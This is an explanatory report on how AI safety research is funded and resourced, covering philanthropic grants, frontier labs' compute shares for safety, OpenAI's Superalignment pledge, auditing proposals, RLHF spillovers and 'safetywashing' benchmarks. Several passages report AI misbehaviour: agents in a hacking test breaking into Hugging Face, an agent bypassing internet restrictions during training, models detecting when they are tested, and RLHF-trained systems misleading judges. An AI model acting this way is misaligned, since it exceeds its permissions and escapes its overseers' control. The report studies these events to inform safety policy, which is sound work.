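Within those limits, the Alignment Project funds a broad range of work, including economics, cognitive science and mathematics. One grant supports LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio that is designing an AI system with as little agency as possible. Open Philanthropy's call set a high bar for new approaches, while the Alignment Project included this design among the three examples it described. Two capable funders made noticeably different choices about the same problem within a year, which is some evidence that funding depends on the funder's taste as well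 as the quality of proposals.

The fund has grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. Company support adds money that governments had not offered, but it also means that companies help pay for research on whether their own products are safe.

### Depending on one funder

Coefficient provides so much of the funding that if it wrongly dismisses an idea, the idea's supporters have few other places to go. Most of its own money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, writes that Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Other donors provided a little over $200 million of that, more than twice as much as the year before, so about four fifths still came from Good Ventures.

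A research group with several funders can still depend on one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced the commitments that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, had received during 2025. It named five principal supporters and said that having a variety of funders would help the group stay independent. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, an online copy of a grant record, lists $28.7 million over three years from Open Philanthropy. If the total was only slightly above $30 million, Open Philanthropy supplied more than nine tenths of it. FAR.AI's staff are probably free to publish what they like, but they would be in serious trouble if Open Philanthropy stopped funding the group.

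The money will let FAR.AI grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. It will also pay for a policy team, fellowships and workshops, so a single grant to a research group can affect who enters the field and whom they meet.

A single large funder has advantages. It can promise several years of salaries and compare projects across the whole field, and its staff learn from hundreds of past grants. Ten foundations of equal size would each have to find their own experts and might all back the same famous laboratories. Concentrated funding is most worrying for work that needs patience and looks strange to outsiders, because such work may need only one enthusiastic funder and is less likely to find one when there are few to ask.

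What happens to small funders therefore matters more than their budgets suggest. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave many newcomers their first grant, is closing. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017 for just under $35 million, or around $43,000 each. Coefficient's grant to Resolution is more than four times that total. The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes its grants as early, fast and "tolerant of failure", usually between $10,000 and $150,000. A grant of that size can support one person working on an unusual idea for a year, but not a team.

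Coefficient has a lot of influence over the specialist safety field, but less over university researchers with ordinary grants. Most of the safety papers at the 2026 machine-learning conferences had no visible link to any known safety funder or organisation.

### Whether money is still scarce

Coefficient's staff say that money is no longer the main limit. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal from spring 2026, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that too few people can find and check the projects. It estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually sit unspent for another year. Coefficient had also closed an open call for proposals because its staff were too busy starting new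 organisations.

An employer advertising a job has an incentive to make it sound important, and one reader objected to the advertisement straight away. He said he could name five safety organisations that could each use another $10 million, and that he had helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund give away millions after a month or two of work. He asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if this was easy, and whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund was doing harm if it was hard.

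According to the reply, a good organisation might still be short of money because it wants other donors so that it depends less on Coefficient, because it could use the money but less well than the next group in line, or because it is waiting for someone at Coefficient to look at its request. Another point in the reply was that finding a founder for an organisation that doesn't exist takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application.

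Both sides may be right. For Coefficient, grantmakers' time is now scarcer than money, so the opportunity cost of investigating one grant is not investigating another. This favours large grants, since checking one proposal for $50 million takes much less work than checking a thousand for $50,000. Money is still scarce for a researcher whose application is waiting. If the $30 million would otherwise have been granted a year later, the new grantmaker only makes the research happen a year sooner. That is worth less than $30 million of extra research unless the next year is unusually important, which Coefficient's staff think it may well be.

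Safety research is also short of certain kinds of people. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new safety organisations, names top talent as the bottleneck. Yet safety fellowships may produce several times as many newcomers in 2026 as the field had full-time technical researchers a year earlier. In the discussion of the hiring appeal, its author said that many grantmaking jobs suit recent graduates, but that Coefficient can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Research groups probably face the same difficulty, because young researchers need someone who can judge whether a problem is worth two years of work, and that judgment takes a long time to develop.

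Good projects seem less scarce than people who can lead them. Coefficient says it turns down good proposals, and the Alignment Project funded fewer than one application in thirteen. Many of the rejected applications were surely weak, but it would be surprising if the best of them was worth nothing. A donor with $1 million could do some good by funding such projects with only an afternoon's work, but a donor with $1 billion would need to hire staff first.

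### What researchers say is missing

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) summarises the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, following a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann write that spending on capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and that the science does not yet adequately cover some severe risks.

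Three needs stand out as urgent because of events in the previous year. One is protection against misuse, such as cyberattacks and fake sexual images. Another is safety for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Users can often train away the refusals a company added before release, so the researchers want safeguards that survive tampering. The third is testing and control of models that can detect when they are being tested. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and the researchers want ways to check that the supervisors are trustworthy.

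The third need fits well with Open Philanthropy's starred topics, which suggests that this preference of the funders is widely shared. The other needs are partly about society. The 2026 edition adds a section on resilience, meaning how well hospitals, software companies and others can cope when prevention fails. Little of that work would count as safety research under the conference classification.

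A lack of research isn't always the main obstacle to safety. Casper and Mindermann call the science of preventing child sexual abuse material comparatively mature. They say the main difficulties are getting companies to adopt it and making safeguards that users can't remove, and that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Where that is true, additional money might do more good if spent on inspections or standards than on another paper.

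This kind of consensus has weaknesses as a guide to spending. Over a hundred contributors agreed that safety research needs more money, and many of them are safety researchers who would benefit from it. They list priorities in seven policy areas but don't rank the areas, which makes it easier for that many people to agree. A funder with enough money for only three areas would have to choose them without the group's guidance.

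### Extreme risks and present harms

Critics of this funding say worry about future catastrophes draws money and attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, misinformation and mistakes in medicine. Strauss and colleagues made a version of this criticism in their study of company and university papers.

When applied to money, the strength of the criticism depends on what the funder would otherwise have supported. Coefficient's other large causes include global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. If it stopped funding work on AI risk, the $1 billion would probably go to those, and research on biased hiring software would gain little. The criticism is stronger for the OpenAI Foundation, which funds both model safety and the protection of young people and could easily have moved money from one to the other. It is also stronger for governments, which often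 have a single budget for AI research, and for researchers, who can't spend the same week on two problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025, *PNAS*) tested how headlines about AI affect public concern in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

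The survey result is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide, but it is much weaker evidence about research, because a foundation needs more money to fund a second project, whereas a person can worry about two things at once. Participants also saw only a few headlines, which is little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and they weren't deciding where to send a grant. A proper test of the criticism would compare funders that suddenly took up extreme risks with similar funders that did not, to see whether the first group's grants for present harms fell relative to the second's.

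The two kinds of work also overlap more than the argument implies. The Singapore priorities include both suicides in which chatbots encouraged vulnerable people and the loss of control over advanced AI. Some research could help with both kinds of problem. For example, a method that removes a dangerous ability from an open-weight model so that nobody can restore it would be useful against fake sexual images and biological weapons. Research on whether a lender's software treats women fairly offers much less to someone worried about AI that deceives its developers, so a funder does have to choose between those two concerns.

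## How AI laboratories divide compute and staff

A frontier company's compute goes to capability research, safety research and paying customers, but also to free public access and to its own staff, who use its models to write code and do office work. Company accounts often group free and internal use with research, which makes it harder to see how much compute goes to research.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an October 2025 interview that senior executives, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, divided the company's chips between research and products, and that the heads of research then divided research's share among projects. A safety team there had to ask for chips from people who were also responsible for making the next model more capable. Anthropic does not disclose how it allocates its chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

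### Research gets more compute than customers do

Anthropic's stock-market prospectus contains the best public accounts. Tom's Hardware used it to compare the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2026, and estimated the figures for free access and research itself:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
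| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Paying customers' share, at most | 44% | 27% |

Gan puts paying customers' share of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 at no more than 38 percent. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts total compute spending that year at $7.3 billion, which implies a maximum share of about 35 percent for the second half. The maximum therefore fell from 44 percent to 35 and then to 27, even though Anthropic more than doubled its spending on serving customers.

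The percentages are upper limits, presumably because the cost of serving customers can include things other than compute. They are also shares of spending, not of chips. When demand exceeds supply, Anthropic buys extra capacity at short notice, usually at a higher price per unit, so a dollar spent on one kind of work may buy less compute than a dollar spent on another.

The best figures for OpenAI are estimates from Epoch AI, which Gan cites, that research and development took about three quarters of the company's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic in 2025 is about 60 percent, which fits the prospectus reasonably well. According to the 2024 estimate (You, 2025), most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments rather than to the final training of the models it released.

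A lab can devote a smaller share of its computing power to research than a rival does and still use more, if its total is larger. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Anthropic had considerably less at the end of 2025, though probably more than a million. If the labs divide their chips in the same proportions as their compute spending, OpenAI's half for research would be about 850,000 H100s, while 60 percent of a million for Anthropic would be 600,000.

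### Safety's share of research compute

Anthropic is the only one of these companies with a recent public figure for safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that each company report how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. On compute, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power that went into Anthropic's AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, 2026.

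Safety's share of the compute used for "AI-driven" research was about 12 percent. Its share of the remaining research compute must therefore have been below 6 percent. Large training runs may explain the difference, since a run that trains the next Claude can occupy many chips without an AI agent directing the work.

Journalists have described these numbers in different ways. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring". This makes the total sound larger than it is, because the percentages are shares of research compute and exclude the chips that serve customers. It also makes the category sound too narrow, because monitoring is only one kind of safety work.

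Gan notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week. That is a short period to measure, because safety's share of compute can change when other research grows or shrinks. Suppose safety experiments use 6 units of compute a week and all other research uses 94. If a large training run ends and the other research falls to 54 units, safety's share rises from 6 to 10 percent, even though safety experiments use no more compute than before. A figure for a whole year would be much more useful.

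Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and warns that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. A researcher who spends six months on the mathematics of agency may use almost no compute. Compute is a better measure of the effort spent on interpretability and training experiments, which make up much of the safety research at companies.

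If the July week was typical, 6 percent of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use over six months would be about $350 million. Coefficient Giving granted roughly that much for technical safety and related work in all of 2025. The two sums buy different things, and the $5.93 billion includes some internal use that isn't research. But an interpretability team inside Anthropic can probably run experiments that few grant-funded groups could afford.

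The company also gives up revenue to provide that compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers, compared with $1.14 a year earlier. At that average rate, $350 million of compute would have brought in about $2.4 billion. The true amount is probably lower, because the next customers might pay less than existing ones. Anthropic might also have used the chips for capability research rather than to serve customers.

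The fall in customers' share of compute is surprising because revenue was rising. Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of research compute above the revenue it would earn from customers, partly because the company wants to stay ahead of its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar view from the company's plans in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, where he interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to competitors if it can't use AI to build better AI. On that view, a safety team competes for chips mainly with the capability team, whose work the company thinks it needs to survive.

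Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Gan points to a passage in which Anthropic says it has delayed releases and limited access to new models while safety measures caught up. Such delays also cost money, and the share of compute spent on safety would not include that cost.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged to give the team 20 percent of the compute it had already secured, over those four years.

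OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of only the compute it had "secured to date", which is much less than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its total every year, so that it had 200, 400 and 800 in the next three. If the team had 20 units in each of the four years, it would get 80 of the 1,500 unit-years available, or about 5 percent. If OpenAI meant one year's use of 20 units, spread over four years, the team would get little more than 1 percent.

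Even so, the team seems not to have received the compute it expected. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team, that its compute had never come close to 20 percent. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. These sources were anonymous, but Leike had already made a similar complaint in public that month, writing on X after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

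OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply across its research. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. In August 2024, after several US senators had asked about the pledge, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

A promise to support safety efforts across the company is broader than a promise to support OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was meant to study AI systems smarter than people. Company-wide safety efforts can also include training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests and running the filters that check its answers, which OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell the product. OpenAI might have kept the broader promise while giving research on superintelligence very little support. It has not published accounts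 that would let an outsider check.

Leike soon joined Anthropic to lead similar research, so OpenAI lost his work but the field did not. OpenAI also lost whatever the team could have learned in its first year with more chips. A laboratory can't easily make up for the lost time by adding compute later, particularly if its models have become much more capable in the meantime.

### What happened to the safety teams

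John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the company's alignment work but left for Anthropic in August 2024. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as people. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, formed in 2024, and moved its few members to other groups.

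It is hard to tell how much safety work stopped. People who move into a product or research group may continue their safety work, and working beside the engineers building a model may help them get their findings used. But they no longer have a manager whose main job is to ask for chips and staff for safety, so they may gradually shift to whatever their new group needs most.

Dispersing safety researchers to other teams also affects the 2025 headcount of the safety field, which included only full-time safety teams. A researcher whom OpenAI moved out of such a team would no longer be counted, even if she kept studying the same problem. The count is therefore weak evidence about how much safety effort OpenAI lost when it reorganised.

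Anthropic has lost safety staff too. *One week in AI safety* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February, warning that the world was in peril. He planned to move to Britain and write poetry, so the field may have lost his research altogether. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary says his departure added to public anxiety about AI, so a resignation can draw attention to a problem even though it leaves fewer people working on it.

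### Changes after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of the training in which its models learn by attempting tasks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

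In September, another agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any operation that involved tools. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's response to incidents involving its own models. Anthropic halted outside tests of the models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In August it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

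The 150 people are nearly four times the number of Anthropic safety researchers in the 2025 headcount, but few of them seem to have moved into safety research. A security engineer might make it harder for a thief to copy a model or for an agent to break out of a test. Someone working on reliability might keep Claude running during busy hours, which matters to customers but has little to do with catastrophic risk. Anthropic gave up mostly product work, such as new features, rather than capability research.

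Pausing training doesn't necessarily give safety research more compute. A company can leave the chips idle, use them to serve more customers, or run other experiments on them. A broad pause can also delay safety research. A researcher testing whether the newest model deceives people while using tools has to run it with tools, which is one of the things OpenAI stopped in September.

These decisions show that companies can move staff and stop training within weeks when their leaders consider a problem urgent, but it is harder to know whether the changes last. Anthropic's published compute figure covers a week in July, before the company moved the engineers. A similar figure from 2027 would help show whether safety research gained anything lasting or the company only dealt with an emergency.

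### Proposals for a fixed share

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes that at least one-third of budgets, which include salaries as well as chips, go to safety. Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute only, so it doesn't show exactly how far the company is from that target. If Anthropic applied the one-third minimum to research compute alone, safety's share would have to rise more than fivefold.

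The amount of compute safety needs to make up a third of research also depends on whether the chips come from capability research or from customers. Suppose a laboratory uses 50 units of compute for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers, the division Gan assumes as a starting point. If customers keep their 45 units, research still has 55 in total, so safety needs about 18 and capability research falls to about 37. If capability research keeps its 50 units, safety needs 25, because total research grows to 75, and customers are left with 25.

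In *How to Pace the US Frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes minimum shares of compute for both customers and transparent safety research. It also proposes a monthly ceiling on risk and limits on which models a company may use for research. The customer minimum prevents a company from meeting the safety minimum by taking all the extra chips from customers rather than from capability research. For example, if customers must get at least 45 percent of the compute and safety research at least 15 percent, capability research can get at most 40 percent.

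Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing development and spending the extra time on safety research. For example, if a safety team completes one project a month and a dangerous level of capability is 18 months away, the team will finish 18 projects in that time. If slower development extends the period to 24 months, the team will finish 24, even if its share of the company's chips stays the same.

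His proposal depends on what other companies do. Anthropic says it would expect its compute figures to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A company that slows alone could lose customers and staff to rivals that carry on, and might have less influence over how safely others build AI. These risks are a serious reason to want coordination, but Anthropic has not promised any extra time for safety research if its rivals refuse.

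The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that policymakers identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move compute and staff out of that research. It could use them to serve customers, build applications, make further automation safer, or help society cope with AI.

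A conditional rule avoids taking chips from useful research before anyone has shown that the research is dangerous. It requires a threshold that companies will reach before the danger, which is hard to choose when nobody has much experience of automated research. A fixed share would start immediately and so build up safety knowledge earlier, but it would also apply in years when the laboratory had too few good safety projects to use the chips well. Economic models can be used to estimate how large the share should be, but the estimates vary a great deal with the models' assumptions.

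None of these rules currently binds the companies. Gan points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires no particular amount of compute for safety. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have independent auditors assess their controls, and have a board committee oversee the results. A company could meet these commitments whether it devoted 1 percent or 30 percent of its compute to safety research.

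### How an auditor could check

Some parts of a compute rule would be fairly easy to enforce. Gan cites research showing that governments can detect and count large amounts of compute, that monitoring chips could verify rules about large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. An auditor could therefore estimate how much compute a laboratory has and, with access to its sales records, how much goes to paying customers.

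Separating safety from capability research is much harder. Suppose one team trains a model to find software flaws so that the company can sell a better programming assistant, and a safety team trains the same model in the same way to learn how much damage a criminal could do with it. The chips perform the same calculations for both teams. The safety team's results might also improve the programming assistant, so even an honest description of the project's purpose may not settle how to classify it.

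Monitoring large training runs would miss much of this work. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and a laboratory may run thousands of them, many too small to attract notice. An auditor would need the laboratory's own records of what each experiment was for. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so records detailed enough for an audit may not exist.

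Suppose an auditor classifies 100 units of research compute and finds 6 that are clearly safety, 64 that are clearly capability, and 30 that could reasonably be either. The 30 might include training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, which makes it both safer and more useful. Safety's share could be anywhere from 6 to 36 percent. A company required to devote a third of its compute to safety could comply by labelling most of the ambiguous work as safety, without changing its experiments.

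The company could also raise safety's percentage by shrinking the total, for example by calling some capability research "product development" and leaving it out of the research budget. Reporting a week between large training runs could raise the percentage further. An auditor would need to settle the definitions in advance and examine a long period, and should report doubtful work as its own category.

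An auditor could also select a few hundred experiments at random, read the code and plans, and ask the researchers what they expected to learn. This would require far more access than outsiders normally get, but Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators use internal systems and data comparable to those its own risk teams have. The evaluators would check metrics such as Anthropic's compute figures.

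A recent investigation suggests that such access is practical. Globaia reports that METR, an independent evaluator, studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. METR used internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping researchers, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR was measuring the speed of progress, but classifying a sample of experiments to estimate safety's share would require much the same cooperation from the company.

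Even a perfect audit of compute would not measure how much safer the models had become. A laboratory could meet a target for safety compute by repeating easy experiments on thousands of chips while a small team with a better idea waited for approval. Gan argues that testing a rule that sets a fixed share for safety also requires measuring how much particular safety work reduces the danger. There is no agreed way to do that, so regulators who adopted such a rule could verify compute use long before they could tell whether it had made models safer.

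## How safety and capability research help each other

A safety team that teaches a model to follow instructions more faithfully may also give its company a better product. This is a capability spillover, an advance in capability that results from safety work. Capability research also helps safety research, because better models give researchers more realistic behaviour to study and can do part of the research. For anyone who wants dangerous systems to arrive later, a spillover is a drawback of a safety project, in addition to the other work the researchers gave up to do it.

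### Training a model on human preferences

The spillover that people argue about most came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write a formula for how good an answer is, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. RLHF turns those judgments into training in four steps:

1. People write good answers to a range of requests, and the developer trains a language model to imitate them.
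2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B))). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is about 73 percent.
4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the computer adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

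The last step usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in step 1, because the language model may otherwise drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. If the penalty is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, an answer that is now 20 times as likely loses about 1.5 points from its score.

Researchers developed the method for language models largely for safety reasons. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, describes its development in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to collect real human judgments straight away rather than simulate them. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018 to apply the method to language models. Christiano took over that team when Irving left, and Jan Leike replaced Christiano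 in 2021.

None of them thought RLHF would be enough for very powerful systems. It rewards answers that look good to human judges, so a system could score well by misleading them. Christiano wanted to get the basic method working so he could move on to harder methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge spot mistakes.

### Whether RLHF sped up commercial chatbots

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users two months later. In the comments under Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He thought that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that it had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

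Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success by only training the model to imitate good conversations (step 1).

The two men therefore disagreed mainly about how much steps 2 to 4 added. Comparisons between two OpenAI models bear on this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the underlying training data, in which case RLHF alone would not explain even that modest difference.

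The other comparison was with the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". A different commenter thought Microsoft had done the training badly, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Both comparisons involve differences besides the training method, so it remains uncertain how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success.

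Both men also estimated how much sooner very advanced AI would arrive because of ChatGPT. Christiano said 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka said 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so his figure for RLHF would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These are guesses, and they leave out anything that came after 2023. Companies now use reinforcement learning to make models better at programming, often with automatic checks instead of human judges. Experience with RLHF may have helped them do this sooner.

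A third critic argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that the size of a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. He thought the timing had been favourable because safety researchers had the method before it was worth much commercially, and companies would have developed it themselves once it was.

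This answer is logically sound, because both halves of the dilemma leave out the size of the benefit. But the estimates in weeks measure only the harm. Judging RLHF also requires estimating how much the early work taught people about safety, which is even harder than estimating its effect on investment.

### Adding up one project's effects

Suppose the safety field produces one unit of knowledge a month and dangerous systems will arrive in month 60, when the world will have 60 units. A new project would add six units of safety knowledge but also bring dangerous systems two months closer. They would then arrive in month 58, when the world would have 58 + 6 = 64 units. Whether this is an improvement depends on what would have happened otherwise.

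| Without the project | Dangerous systems arrive | Safety knowledge by then | Effect of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything similar | Month 60 | 60 | +4 |
| A company finds the product improvement anyway, but learns nothing about safety | Month 58 | 58 | +6 |
| Another group does the same project | Month 58 | 64 | 0 |
| The same researchers do a safety project worth 5 units, with no spillover | Month 60 | 65 | −1 |
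| Another team makes the same safety findings in a way that doesn't help products | Month 60 | 66 | −2 |

The project is the same in every row, so nobody can judge it by its results alone. Christiano's defence of RLHF is closest to the case in which a company finds the product improvement anyway. He also found one objection fairly compelling, and it resembles the case in which the researchers choose a different project. Most of the work meant to build on RLHF didn't go well with models as large as GPT-3 and only started working later. He had expected debate and similar methods to work with models roughly a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. The team could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied something that worked at a small scale.

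The example also assumes that every month is equally valuable. Suppose researchers learn three units a month just before dangerous systems arrive, because they have better models to study, and the spillover removes two of those months. The loss is six units, and the project's gain disappears even if nobody else would have done anything similar. If the spillover instead shortens an early period, when researchers learn more slowly, the loss is only two units.

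Christiano also thought the harm was small because avoiding a spillover may only postpone progress. If safety researchers had left RLHF alone, investors might have underestimated language models for longer and then spent more quickly once they saw what the models could do. In the example, dangerous systems would then arrive closer to month 58 even without the project, so the project would bring their arrival forward by less than two months. The argument is plausible for a method that companies were close to finding, but weaker for an unexpected discovery that might have taken competitors ten years. A formal model can represent a spillover as a single number, but someone still has to estimate that number for each kind of research.

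### When a safety test measures capability

If safety and capability overlap, a company could improve its models in the ordinary way and present the result as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how easily this could happen by looking at benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for scoring models.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's scores into a single weighted capability score, choosing the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if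 there is no relationship and −1 if the order is reversed.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving conversational answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
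| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates at 0.8 with capability ranks models much as another capability test would. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. MT-Bench is relevant to the dispute over RLHF because it tests roughly what RLHF trains for, and more capable models did better on it. On the safety benchmarks with negative correlations, more capable models scored worse because they knew more that could help make weapons and agreed with users more readily.

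How a score is calculated can matter as much as what it is meant to measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model gives every answer with 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time, while another gives every answer with 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second has 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The difference is entirely due to accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, compared with 0.20 between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone.

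They concluded that safety researchers should report how closely a new benchmark tracks capability, and should spend less effort on problems that larger models will probably solve anyway. An additional researcher adds little if the improvement would happen without them. They also suggested that work is often mislabelled as safety research because companies want to look responsible, applicants want grants, and people tend to count anything a safety team publishes. Any of these could also inflate the counts of safety papers.

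A correlation between models doesn't show that capability caused the better safety scores. The companies that train the largest models may also spend the most on safety training, in which case both rankings would reflect their budgets. A trend among the chat models of 2024 also doesn't guarantee that a far more capable system will be truthful when it could gain something by lying. Ren and colleagues went further than their evidence when they called alignment theory, which reasons from abstract arguments about future risks, a counterproductive guide to research. Their data show that people's intuitions about particular benchmarks are often wrong. The data don't cover work such as agent foundations, which hardly ever produces a benchmark score, or interpretability, the largest subject among safety papers at the main conferences.

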